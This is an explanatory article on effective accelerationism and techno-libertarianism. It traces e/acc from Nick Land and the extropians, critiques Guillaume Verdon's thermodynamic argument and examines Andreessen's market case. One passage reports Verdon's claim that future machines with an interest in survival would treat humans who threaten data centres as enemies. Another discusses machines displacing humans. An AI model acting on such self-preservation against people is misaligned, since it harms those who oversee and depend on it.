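# Effective accelerationism and techno-libertarian views on AI: what they claim and how many people hold them

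## Where accelerationist and techno-libertarian views of AI came from

Some technologists, investors and writers want companies to build artificial intelligence (AI) as fast as possible, while most polls find that the public would prefer slower development. People disagree about how many belong to the first group, and the answer depends partly on which of several overlapping views they count.

AI accelerationism is the view that AI development should go as fast as possible and that slowing it does more harm than good. In *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI*, Okolo (2025) calls effective accelerationism its most prominent form. This movement, usually written "e/acc", began online in 2022, and its members defend fast AI development with arguments from physics and markets. Techno-libertarianism is the view that free individuals and firms should develop technology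 and that the state should largely keep out. Techno-optimists believe that technology and growth solve most human problems, but they may still favour plenty of regulation.

People often hold all three views together, but each can stand alone. The *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein is a techno-optimist but not a techno-libertarian or an accelerationist. He is a leading voice for "abundance", which Nadia Asparouhova (2024), in *Tech Strikes Back*, describes as removing institutional roadblocks to clean energy, housing, public works and scientific research. Much of that is work for governments. The programmers who fought US export controls on encryption in the 1990s were techno-libertarians. They wanted the state to leave their code alone but did not call for faster technological progress, and many acted more from fear of computerised surveillance than from hope. The British philosopher Nick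 Land comes closest to accelerationism on its own. He advises people to cooperate with the process instead of resisting it, but he has argued for authoritarian city-states ruled by computers, according to a *New Yorker* essay that reappeared as Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026). When Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*, asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, Land answered that the categories "don't apply here".

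### From French theory to "/acc"

*The no-human future* (Lê, 2026) traces the word "accelerationism" to a 2010 book by the British theorist Benjamin Noys. Noys, a critic, applied it to a strand of French thought whose proponents wished "to radicalise capitalism itself: the worse the better". Later accelerationists most often quote a passage from *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and the psychoanalyst Félix Guattari asked whether a revolutionary should withdraw from the world market or push further into it. They leaned towards pushing further, and borrowed the phrase "accelerate the process" from Nietzsche to describe this.

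Land explained this process in an essay that the blog Obsolete Capitalism (2017) reposted. He began with the thermostat, which uses negative feedback to correct any drift from the chosen temperature. Under positive feedback, each change causes a larger one, and the system moves ever further from its starting point. Land held that capitalism is a positive feedback circuit in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and break down whatever is fixed, a loosening that Deleuze and Guattari had called "deterritorialization". He concluded that the circuit has no purpose beyond its own growth and that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

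According to *Is there a Future for Accelerationism*, Noys objected that each of the French versions reaches a point where nobody can tell the radical's strategy from capital's. Land accepted this result and made it his doctrine, arguing in his essay that destroying capitalism and intensifying it are the same act.

Land had worked out much of this at the University of Warwick, where in 1995 he and the philosopher Sadie Plant founded the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group that mixed French theory with cyberpunk fiction and rave music. According to Lê, he first hoped for an insurrection against capitalism, but from about 1993 he came to think that capitalism's machines would do more than any insurgent to end human dominance. "Nothing human makes it out of the near future," he told a conference in 1994. He left academia after a breakdown in the late 1990s, moved to Shanghai, and in 2012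 published the essay that gave the anti-democratic "Dark Enlightenment" its name.

Nick Land later gained admirers in Silicon Valley. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has called him his favourite philosopher, and in early 2026 about a hundred people, some of them from OpenAI and Anthropic, came to a San Francisco mansion to hear him speak. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes the party and the reporter's visit the next day to their father, who lives across the Bay and had never heard of Land or accelerationism.

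Land's readers split into factions. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-accelerationism that would keep modern technology and get rid of capitalism. Land replied that nobody could separate the two, since anything that reliably speeds up society is capital. By 2017 younger writers were calling themselves "unconditional" accelerationists, aligned with neither left nor right. On Twitter the camps were called "l/acc", "r/acc" and "u/acc", and e/acc later borrowed the suffix. Far-right militant accelerationism is a different movement with the same name, whose adherents use terrorist violence to bring on social collapse and a white ethnostate.

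### Cyber-libertarians and extropians

The other source of these views is American and owes little to French philosophy. In February 1996 John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". He wrote it in response to a new US law against indecent material online, and he told the world's governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He argued that people online would make their own rules by consent, and that states had neither the right nor the means to impose theirs.

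Two London academics, Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron, had already criticised this outlook in "The Californian Ideology" (1995). They argued that West Coast writers had combined the counterculture's dislike of authority with free-market economics, and that these writers had the history wrong. Public money, much of it from the defence budget, had paid for early computers and for the network that became the internet, a point techno-libertarians have had to answer ever since.

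The extropians applied the same politics to more distant technologies. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and a mailing list followed. The group used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, a growth in order, intelligence and vitality. Their principles included boundless expansion and "spontaneous order", a term the economist Friedrich Hayek popularized for order that arises without central direction. A veteran of the lists, writing in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, finds the whole agenda again in e/acc, from mind uploading to space expansion, and is content with its "radically libertarian slant". This is one man's recollection, but the two movements clearly overlap in subject matter.

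Some of e/acc's opponents also came from the extropian movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who did much to spread the idea that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, both posted on the extropian list in the 1990s. At the time, Yudkowsky wanted to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. He later changed his mind. According to Asparouhova, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, turned to the risks of AI in 2005.

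### How e/acc began

E/acc grew out of late-night audio conversations on Twitter (now X) during the Covid pandemic. The speakers used pseudonyms, and many of them worked for large technology companies and, Asparouhova writes, were frustrated by their employers' modest ambitions. Two regulars were "Beff Jezos", a play on the name of Amazon's founder, and "Bayeslord". In a transcript from early 2023, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Bayeslord recalls five or ten listeners, perhaps twenty, at three or four in the morning.

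They bonded over a dislike of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many effective altruists work on AI risk, especially existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bayeslord was also worried by Bostrom's 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which considered whether some future invention might make it easy to devastate civilisation, and discussed worldwide surveillance and stronger global government as ways to prevent that. Bayeslord took this as a recommendation, which overstates it, since Bostrom was asking what safety would require if the hypothesis were true. By early 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, a large funder of EA causes, was building political influence, and Bayeslord feared that people with such ideas would soon be able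 to act on them.

The name "e/acc" was a joke about effective altruists. Jezos says in the transcript that the group "decided to troll them a bit", and he thinks a user called Zesty came up with the name. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the first posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022. On 31 May, the user @zestular, also known as Swarthy, published a newsletter that defined the term and distinguished it from effective altruism and right-accelerationism. The longer founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, followed on 10 July. In it, Jezos argued for acceleration by appealing to thermodynamics and to a similarity between markets and natural selection.

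The *Notes* borrow mostly vocabulary from Land. They credit him in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they look forward to a "technocapital singularity", a phrase from his 1994 talk. Lê argues that Silicon Valley's accelerationists have misread Land, because they expect the techno-capital machine to serve people and he expected it to discard them. This criticism fits Andreessen, who has written that the machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is". It fits Jezos less well, since he wrote that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" and counted himself a post-humanist. *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (Noys, 2025) classifies e/acc as right accelerationism. The politics of the *Notes*, though, are closer to those of the extropians than to the Dark Enlightenment. In them, Jezos trusted competition, distrusted central control,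 and did not argue for monarchy or against democracy.

The quarrel with EA was about money as well as AI. Mother Jones reports that Jezos called giving to charity "a waste", arguing that charities don't sustain themselves and grow as companies do, and told people to invest in startups instead.

The founders had two labels for their opponents. A "doomer" is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, and a "decel", short for decelerationist, is someone who wants to slow it down. Both are terms of abuse, and the second also implies a motive. In the transcript, Jezos treats slowing technology and seeking control over other people as the same goal. "Decel" is a loose label that can cover people with very different views. In the same conversation, Jezos praised Elon Musk as someone who understood the need to accelerate, but in March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause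 work on their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bayeslord has said that work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, is valuable, and many "decels" would agree. The word has since been used well beyond its first targets. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* applies it to Donald Trump.

For most of 2022 e/acc was tiny, and the posts Know Your Meme collected from that year drew around two hundred likes each. Bayeslord credits its later spread to the founders' decision to write very little down. They published some principles but declined to write long rebuttals, which gave critics little to attack. This also made e/acc easy to join, since people could share its attitude without accepting its claims about physics. Asparouhova, who thinks the movement is an overdue corrective, makes a similar point when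 she calls it a "cultural mirror" with no agenda of its own. She notes that many of the technologists it attracted had nothing to do with AI but were tired of hearing that their industry did harm.

Well-known people then took up the label. In the early 2023 conversation, Andreessen said he was unsure whether he was "a full effective accelerationist", but he thought society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, so it should "slam the throttle forward". Jezos told him he had "nailed it". Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, both put "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles, and that October Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which named Jezos among its patron saints. Asparouhova also lists Chris Prucha of Notion, Ciaran Lee of Intercom and the science investor Jim O'Neill among those whose attention the movement caught, but she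 says only that some people on her list displayed the label. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted "You cannot out-accelerate me", which could have been either banter or a show of support. Anyone could add the tag to a profile, and many people who agreed with the founders never did, so the tags are a poor guide to how many accelerationists there were.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman, then reinstated him within a week. According to Émile Torres (2023), in *'Effective Accelerationism' and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, some commentators explained the affair as a fight between effective altruists and accelerationists. Business news outlets were now covering effective accelerationism, which had begun as an online joke eighteen months earlier.

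On 1 December *Forbes* reporter Emily Baker-White identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian who had trained as a theoretical physicist and worked on quantum computing at Google before founding a chip company, Extropic. A forensic laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver matched recordings of Jezos's voice to Verdon's. *Forbes* defended naming him as being in the public interest. Verdon had not wanted to be named, and Pirate Wires' *thot police forbes has doxed beff* (2023) accused the magazine of extracting an interview from him "under extreme emotional duress". Being named did no visible harm to his standing. Later that month, Mollman's *Fortune* article *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (2023) reported Beff Jezos's opinion of the billionaires' space plans.

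## The argument from physics

Verdon and Bayeslord presented *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* as a "physics-first view" of their movement. Other advocates of fast AI development usually begin with what people stand to gain from it, such as cures and higher incomes. Verdon and Bayeslord began with how matter behaves when energy flows through it. They wrote a string of loose points and not a proof, but the points add up to an argument:

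1. When an outside source of energy drives matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into structures that capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Life is such a structure. Living things replicate because more consumers use up free energy faster, and evolution is a special case of this tendency.
3. Intelligence is a quicker form of the same adaptation, since it lets an organism spot patterns that lead to more resources.
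4. Firms, states and markets are larger structures of the same kind. Capitalism is itself a form of intelligence, which sends resources wherever civilisation can use them to grow.
5. The universe therefore favours futures with bigger and smarter civilisations that use more energy.
6. People should help this process along and not resist it.

Only the last step concerns what anyone should do. The others are claims about the world, and some are much better supported than others.

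### England's bound

In physics, a dissipative structure is something that keeps itself in order by using up free energy. *Entropy, Ecology and Evolution* counts organisms as dissipative structures because entropy rises faster when sunlight falls on a plant than when it falls on lifeless ground. It is undisputed that living things speed up the production of entropy. The claim that matter tends to turn into things that do this is harder to establish, and Verdon and Bayeslord supported it by citing work that the physicist Jeremy England did at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

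In *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, a preprint of his 2013 paper, England (2012) asked how much heat a thing must give off to copy itself. He started from a rule about microscopic steps in a system whose surroundings stay at a steady temperature. The more heat the system gives off as it passes from one arrangement of its atoms to another, the less likely the reverse step is compared with the forward one. The ratio of the forward probability to the reverse grows exponentially with the heat given off.

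England then sorted the arrangements into two groups, those with one bacterium and those with two, and averaged over each. This gave him a minimum for the entropy that replication produces. It must be at least the logarithm of the chance of going from one bacterium to two, divided by the chance of going back. Over a short time those chances are roughly proportional to the rates of growth and decay, which gives the published form of the bound:

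βΔq + Δs ≥ ln(g/δ)

- g is the rate at which one replicator makes copies of itself.
- δ is the rate at which a replicator falls back into exactly the ingredients it came from.
- Δq is the heat that one replication releases into the surroundings.
- β is 1/(kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Multiplying by β turns the heat into a quantity of entropy.
- Δs is the change in the internal entropy of the replicators and their ingredients, in units of k.
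- ln is the natural logarithm.

The left-hand side is the total entropy that one replication produces, and its minimum rises with faster growth or slower decay. England applied this to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in about an hour and has a half-life of four years. It must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. For DNA, which has a half-life of about 30 million years, the same calculation gives a minimum of 16 kilocalories. That is more than the reaction supplies, so DNA could not copy itself this way at that speed. For the bacterium *E. coli*, the preprint put the real heat output at less than three times the minimum. The published version put it at about six times the minimum, according to MIT News' *how quickly can a bacterium grow*.

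England found a minimum amount of heat that a replicator must release, which is higher for replicators that copy themselves faster or last longer. This does not imply that the replicators releasing the most heat win, since a bacterium that wasted twice as much heat would meet the minimum more easily but gain nothing from it.

Physicists have also disagreed about how far the bound applies to real organisms. The mathematical physicist David Ruelle derived England's relation another way in *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) and judged that it rested on "serious physical ideas". Kolchinsky, in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates* (2024), accepted the general framework but argued that the usual interpretation of the result is wrong, because no replicator can have both rates the formula requires.

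In the simplest case, a replicator X turns an ingredient A into another X. The reverse reaction requires two Xs to meet, so its rate rises with the square of the population, but the formula needs a fixed rate per replicator. X might instead break down into A on its own. But then A can also turn into X on its own, and wherever X disappears mainly through the first process, it must appear mainly through the second, which means it is not really copying itself.

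Real organisms avoid this difficulty because they die by a process separate from replication and decay into waste other than their own food. Kolchinsky put the observed death rate of *E. coli*, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, into the formula and got a minimum of 7.6 units of entropy. England estimated that a dividing cell produces roughly 330 billion, so biologists can learn almost nothing from that minimum.

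### From the bound to the "will of the universe"

Verdon and Bayeslord cited "dissipative adaptation", a later and more speculative idea of England's, rather than the bound itself. *Self-replication of a quantum artificial organism driven by single-photon pulses* describes it as a proposal that the thermodynamics of driven systems could generalise Darwinian evolution, even to things that do not replicate. A 2014 *Quanta* article on England's work, quoted by the forum user Pythagorean in *A "new" thermodynamic theory of life*, claimed only that driven matter "will often gradually restructure itself" to dissipate more energy. The *Notes* present this tendency as a law, under which the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy.

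The exponential in the physics compares the probability of a process with that of its reversal. A dropped egg is overwhelmingly more likely to break than a broken egg is to reassemble. Comparing two different futures for an egg, such as an omelette and a chick, also requires knowing how likely each is to turn back into the egg. The future that gives off more heat is exponentially favoured only if those two probabilities are equal, and in general they are not. England's work is therefore compatible with the tendency in the first premise, and may help explain it in some driven systems, but he did not show that the universe as a whole tends towards greater energy use.

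The bound does not favour intelligence either. Its terms are heat, entropy, growth and decay, and a cell can do well on all of them without a brain. Origin-of-life researchers do not take even the link between thermodynamics and evolution for granted. *On the Emergence of Autonomous Chemical Systems through Dissipation Kinetics* starts by remarking that there is "no obvious connection" between the two, and proposes that metabolism connects them.

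Verdon gave a newer answer in July 2026, when the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed him for the *Manifold* podcast episode *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*. He now starts from persistence, arguing that anything that lasts has to predict its surroundings well enough to avoid fatal surprises, and has to grow smarter as those surroundings grow more complex. This is a reasonable account of why some lineages evolved brains, but a poor general law, since bacteria have lasted for more than three billion years without them. Verdon also told Hsu that evolution had not been selecting for the highest possible human intelligence, which is odd if the universe tends towards greater intelligence.

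Verdon takes the link between prediction and survival from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and said he was preparing papers with people from Friston's circle. The two men use "free energy" to mean different things. Friston's is a statistical quantity that roughly measures how badly a creature's model of the world fits what it senses, and in his theory creatures keep it low. Verdon wants civilisation to capture ever larger amounts of free energy in the physicist's sense, such as the energy in fuel. He told Hsu that the two quantities are correlated, which the promised papers would need to show.

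The word "utility" causes a similar problem. Early on, the *Notes* say that successful matter converts free energy into entropy, but near the end they say that successful civilisations convert free energy into "utility". These are different, since a forest fire produces a great deal of entropy and no utility. Much of the argument's appeal depends on readers not noticing the change.

### Measuring progress in watts

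To say whether civilisation is advancing, Verdon borrows a measure from astronomy. In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted possible civilisations by whether they commanded the power of a planet, a star or a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later turned these classes into a continuous scale:

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. A Type I civilisation, with K equal to 1, uses 10¹⁶ watts, and each further type uses ten billion times as much as the one before. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The base-10 logarithm of that is 13.3, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73. Because the scale is logarithmic, reaching Type I would require a 500-fold increase in power. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, that would take a little over 300 years.

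Hsu illustrated e/acc's goal to Verdon with two imagined alien visits. Aliens who came today would find some apes who had built cities and sent a probe or two out of their solar system. If they came back later and found half the Sun's output in use, which puts K at about 2.03, e/acc would have succeeded. Verdon accepted this as a fair statement of what the movement wants. He gives career advice on the same basis, saying that each person should choose the available option that would do most to raise civilisation's place on the scale. He calls this following the "Kardashev gradient", and says it is why he left quantum computing to found Extropic.

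K's obvious weakness is that it measures only power. A planet covered in electric heaters would score as high as one covered in laboratories using the same power. Verdon partly addresses this by adding a second factor, intelligence per watt. Multiplying it by the number of watts, he said, gives the total intelligence of civilisation, which he called "the ultimate good". Extropic aims for a 10,000-fold gain in intelligence per watt. That would raise the product as much as a 10,000-fold rise in power, equivalent to 0.4 on the Kardashev scale, but K itself would not change. The product is a more sensible goal than K, but it lacks the objectivity Verdon wanted from physics, because power can be measured in watts and there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

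Verdon also has a simple model of why more intelligence means faster progress. Each mind working on a problem has some small chance per year of a breakthrough, so the number of breakthroughs grows in proportion to the number of minds. He gave nuclear fusion as an example of a problem that very clever people have not solved but that might be solved with much more thinking. The model assumes that the minds try different things and that ideas do not get harder to find. A million copies of one AI system may well make the same mistakes, in which case progress would still speed up, but by less than he suggests.

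### Variance and central control

Verdon's distrust of central control also comes from biology. The *Notes* cite the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. Verdon and Bayeslord applied this to companies, laws and technologies. They argued that planners like to reduce variety to make a system easier to steer, which slows its adaptation. They added that no planner can model a chaotic economy well enough to control it, even with total surveillance, and that a hierarchy fails badly when someone corrupts its top.

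Hsu told Verdon that the safety camp would probably welcome all the variety it could get, provided someone kept down the risk of the worst outcomes for humans. Verdon said nobody can do this, because rare extreme events include great inventions as well as disasters, and cutting off the extremes eliminates both.

But societies do restrict one side of the range, for instance when they ban private ownership of nerve gas and leave the rest of chemistry alone. Fisher's theorem also applies only if some of the population survives. Selection improves a population by removing the failures and keeping the rest. This works for startups, because a thousand can fail without harming the others, but an accident that killed everyone would leave nothing to select from. Whether AI could cause such an accident is a separate dispute, which the theorem cannot settle in Verdon's favour.

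His greatest worry about AI is a large gap in power. He told Hsu that a company or country with far more capable systems than everyone else could predict the others and dominate them. He therefore wants capabilities to spread, and he sees open-source models as an imperfect way to do that. In the same interview, he proposed extending the First Amendment to "synthetic speech" and creating a Second Amendment for computing power, so that no government could keep advanced AI to itself. Many people who want slower development share his fear of concentrated power. His remedy fits less easily with his call for speed, because a race can just as easily widen the leader's advantage. He relies on there being enough strong competitors to prevent that.

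He said he used to favour pure decentralisation but now thinks "a balance is important", in which a central authority sets a few broad terms, as the US central bank sets an interest rate, and leaves the rest to firms. He could imagine some AI rules that work this way, but he thought it best to have no regulation until people understood how the technology works.

### Hyperstition

The idea Verdon now uses most often, "hyperstition", does not appear in the *Notes*. The word comes from Land's circle at Warwick and means a belief that helps to make itself true. Verdon argues that people steer towards the future they expect, as a driver drifts towards whatever he is looking at, so people who dwell on AI catastrophe make it more likely. He compared them to researchers who study dangerous viruses to prevent a pandemic and then let one escape from the laboratory.

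Verdon's best example is the AI industry. By his account, people who feared human-level AI described it so vividly that business leaders saw a product worth building and hired them to build it. John Greer, one of his interviewers, added that Sam Altman had given Eliezer Yudkowsky some of the credit. Verdon also warned that if humans threaten to bomb data centres, future machines with an interest in survival would have a reason to treat humans as enemies.

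In these cases, belief affected the outcome by changing what somebody did. But fear can also lead people to prevent what they fear. Programmers who expected computers to fail at the turn of the millennium spent years repairing them, and there were few failures. When Verdon says that AI doom becomes much less likely if people stop thinking about it, he assumes that worry mostly leads people to build dangerous things and seldom to make them safe. He gave no evidence for that beyond his examples. His claim is also hard to reconcile with his support for alignment work, which requires somebody to think about the danger.

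### Is, ought and the inevitable

The standard objection is that facts about where the universe is heading cannot by themselves show that anyone should want to go there. The philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers move from what "is" to what "ought" to be without explaining how. A reader who commented under the *Notes* illustrated the objection with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the "will of the universe" is for her body to return its nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor may be right about the chemistry but still has given no reason to let her die.

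A commenter in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, wrote that accelerationists usually reply that fighting the universe is useless because you will lose. The commenter called this defeatism from a movement that thinks of itself as brave. The reply also doesn't answer the criticism, because whatever you lose to may still be bad.

Verdon had a fuller reply by 2026. He said he had set out to find a morality that would hold for any kind of mind, biological or not. He offered it as a rival to hedonic utilitarianism, the view that the good is pleasure and the absence of suffering, which he associates with effective altruism. He argued to Hsu that pleasure and pain are only the body's rough estimate of whether it will survive, with pain serving as a warning of death. In his view, ethics should therefore aim directly at persistence, which physics can measure,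 whereas maximising pleasure leads to slot machines and drugs. He answered those who find this inhuman by saying that people once resisted Galileo for removing the Earth from the centre of the universe.

This is a plausible account of why pain evolved, but it doesn't show that pain matters only as a signal. Hunger evolved to make animals eat, and a starving person's misery is still important. Galileo was right about a matter of fact, where the planets are, but he made no discovery about what to value. When Verdon does say why persistence is worth having, he goes beyond physics. He called lifelike matter "extremely rare", which can be measured, but also "extremely precious", which is a value judgement.

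The argument is stronger if he admits this and starts from the premise that life and intelligence are good and should last, which most people would accept. In the podcast *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the technology investor Joe Lonsdale presented e/acc in roughly this way, as compatible with religion and other ethical systems. Physics would then help only with how to achieve that goal. But an opponent of fast AI development can accept the same premise and conclude that being careful with intelligence is the way to make it last.

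It is also unclear why an inevitable process should need a movement. Verdon told Hsu that progress is inevitable and that people "don't actually have the power to stop" it. In the same interview he said that the world is far more steerable than most people think, and that outcomes would have been "pretty bad" without his side's efforts to change opinion. Hyperstition makes the tension worse, because if beliefs decide which future arrives, no particular future was certain.

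He can reconcile these statements up to a point. His slogan, "Accelerate or die", is addressed to particular people and countries. On this reading, some group will go ahead, and the rest can join it or fade away. He said people can choose whether to cause "unnecessary suffering on the way there", although he had earlier dismissed suffering as something that is not part of physics. The physics therefore provides little basis for judging the policies in dispute, since a ten-year pause in AI development would make little difference over the three centuries to Type I.

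Verdon's real case against a pause has to rest on the claim that it would never end. He described a scenario in which a world government keeps the only advanced AI for itself and uses it to manufacture public consent. Progress stops, and eventually an asteroid arrives that nobody has the technology to deflect. His opponents fear a different irreversible loss, caused by AI itself. Deciding between the two requires judgements about governments and machines that cannot be derived from thermodynamics.

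The last difficulty is that, by the measures Verdon proposes, a future without humans could count as a success. A civilisation of machines around the Sun would score higher than any number of contented people on Earth. Hsu asked him what he would say to someone who was attached to the human body and would not accept any replacement, however superior. Verdon answered that he understood the attachment, since evolution had produced it, but that one should try to see the whole contest from outside. He predicted that humans who never change will die out, while others will alter their genes or merge with machines, and purely artificial minds will go their own way. He said that "anything that can happen will happen" and that he was at peace with it.

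Verdon does not want humans gone. He spoke of a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither side lives off the other, and suggested that AI could help people live longer and become more intelligent. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many writers on AI risk gather, wrote under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* that it was a smear to say Verdon would accept a murderous AI, because he has said that a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That shows what he hopes for, but it protects humans only while they add to the total consciousness, and machines might add more. In the *Notes*, Verdon and Bayeslord dismiss the opposite worry, that unconscious machines might take over, by asserting that evolution would put such "zombies" at a disadvantage. They give no argument for this, and it is easy to imagine a machine that competes well without any inner life.

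The same commenter thought the real disagreement was over whether markets naturally align different parties' interests. Verdon said much the same to Hsu. He pointed out that companies already combine people and computers, and that trade gives selfish parties a reason to serve one another, so it could do the same between humans and machines. That would hold as long as humans had something the machines wanted to buy.

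## The argument from markets and liberty

Most people who want fast AI development argue, without mentioning thermodynamics, that free people trading with each other will find better uses for AI than any official could plan. They also argue that holding AI back will make everyone poorer and cause some deaths.

The best-known statement of this case comes from Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In June 2023 the firm published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World", in which he responds to five common fears about AI and says the risk to worry about is China getting ahead. Four months later, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) extended the argument to technology in general. He reasoned that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only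 technology remains because populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited. *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics* defends this part of the manifesto. Most economists would agree that technological progress drives long-run growth, but they disagree about what follows for AI policy.

In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that the law should let people try new technologies without asking first, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. Under the opposite rule, the precautionary principle, the inventor has to show that the technology is safe. Thierer's main example was the internet, which American law mostly left alone in the 1990s. American companies went on to dominate the industry, though they also had plentiful venture capital and, as Barbrook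 and Cameron had pointed out, decades of public money behind them.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, contributed the argument that technological progress outside computing has slowed since about 1970. He made it in "The End of the Future" (2011), and he has often blamed regulation, which he says restricted medicine, energy and transport but not software. The economist Robert Gordon's figures in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) support the claim of a slowdown. Total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital don't explain, grew about a third as fast after 1970 as in the previous fifty years. But Gordon attributes the earlier growth to electricity and the combustion engine, unusually important inventions that could happen only once. If he is right, deregulation would achieve less than Thiel hopes.

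Of the three, Thiel has changed his mind the most about AI. In 2018 he called it "communist" because he expected it to help central governments watch and direct people. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he wanted AI to go ahead, mainly because he saw little else that could end the stagnation, and he guessed that it would matter about as much as the internet had. Thierer, who had earlier defended a presumption, proposed in 2024 that Congress pass a law declaring a "learning period" with a moratorium on new AI rules. Andreessen seems not to have changed his mind, since in January 2026 his firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2026), a 2023 conversation in which the two partners defend the manifesto.

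### What regulators cannot know

Andreessen's case for markets relies on Friedrich Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Hayek asked how an economy can use facts that no single person knows. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers who know nothing about the cause use less of it or switch to something else. A planner would first have to find out who could most easily do without tin, and people have much of that knowledge only because they do the work. Andreessen similarly argues that the people closest to the buyer have the information and the centre "knows nothing".

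A regulator who had to approve each use of AI would face the same problem. Nobody in 1993 could have listed what people would do with the web, and the best uses of AI may well come from nurses and accountants who have not tried it yet. Regulators also have a reason to be too cautious, because the people harmed by a product they approved are easier to identify than the people a rejected product would have helped.

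This is a strong argument against planning how people use AI, but a weaker one against rules on harm. Prices reflect what buyers and sellers want, but not the interests of everyone else, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake video or patients whose hospital loses its computers to an AI-assisted attack. Hayek recognized this limit in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he accepted bans on poisonous substances and limits on working hours, and gave factory smoke as an example of a harm that prices don't reflect. Andreessen said little about such harms, although he was writing after a decade in which people had widely blamed his industry for inequality and misinformation, as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted.

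*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) accuses effective accelerationists of "blind faith in markets". It argues that competition and profit push companies to put speed before safety, and that a better economy would aim for enough for everyone instead of endless growth. The charge is a little unfair to Andreessen, who accepts criminal law and thinks markets should pay for basic research and welfare. He responds to worries about misuse by saying that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes. He would prosecute offenders, ban any new bad use once it is identified, and use AI for defence.

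That works for bank fraud, but not so well when the damage is more than anyone could pay for or the culprit doesn't expect to survive. This is why governments control explosives before anyone commits a crime with them. Thierer also makes an exception for harms that are catastrophic, immediate or irreversible, so he and many advocates of AI safety disagree mainly about how much evidence a government should have before it acts.

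Andreessen asked what testable hypothesis the people who fear AI are offering, and what would prove them wrong. The question is fair and partly answerable, since researchers can test whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen. But waiting for proof of an unprecedented catastrophe may mean waiting until it happens. Hayek's argument even supports a rule requiring companies to publish their test results, because the company that trained a model knows far more about it than any official does.

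### Who gets the gains

In the manifesto, Andreessen wrote that creators of technology capture only about 2 per cent of its economic value, and concluded that innovation is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". The figure comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) by the economist William Nordhaus. He compared the gains from rising productivity in the US economy outside farming from 1948 to 2001 with the profits that companies made beyond a normal return on their capital. He estimated that innovators keep about 7 per cent of the gain at first and that competition then erodes their advantage by around a fifth each year, while the public goes on benefiting. Over the whole life of an innovation, that leaves them with 2.2 per cent.

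Nordhaus estimated an average for a whole economy over half a century. Most of the innovations in that average were easy to copy, and AI may not be. Training a leading model is very expensive but running another copy is cheap, so a few companies could end up with most of the market. Andreessen replies that "markets prevent monopolies and cartels", but his fellow investor Thiel advised founders in *Zero to One* (2014) to build a monopoly, because competition destroys profits.

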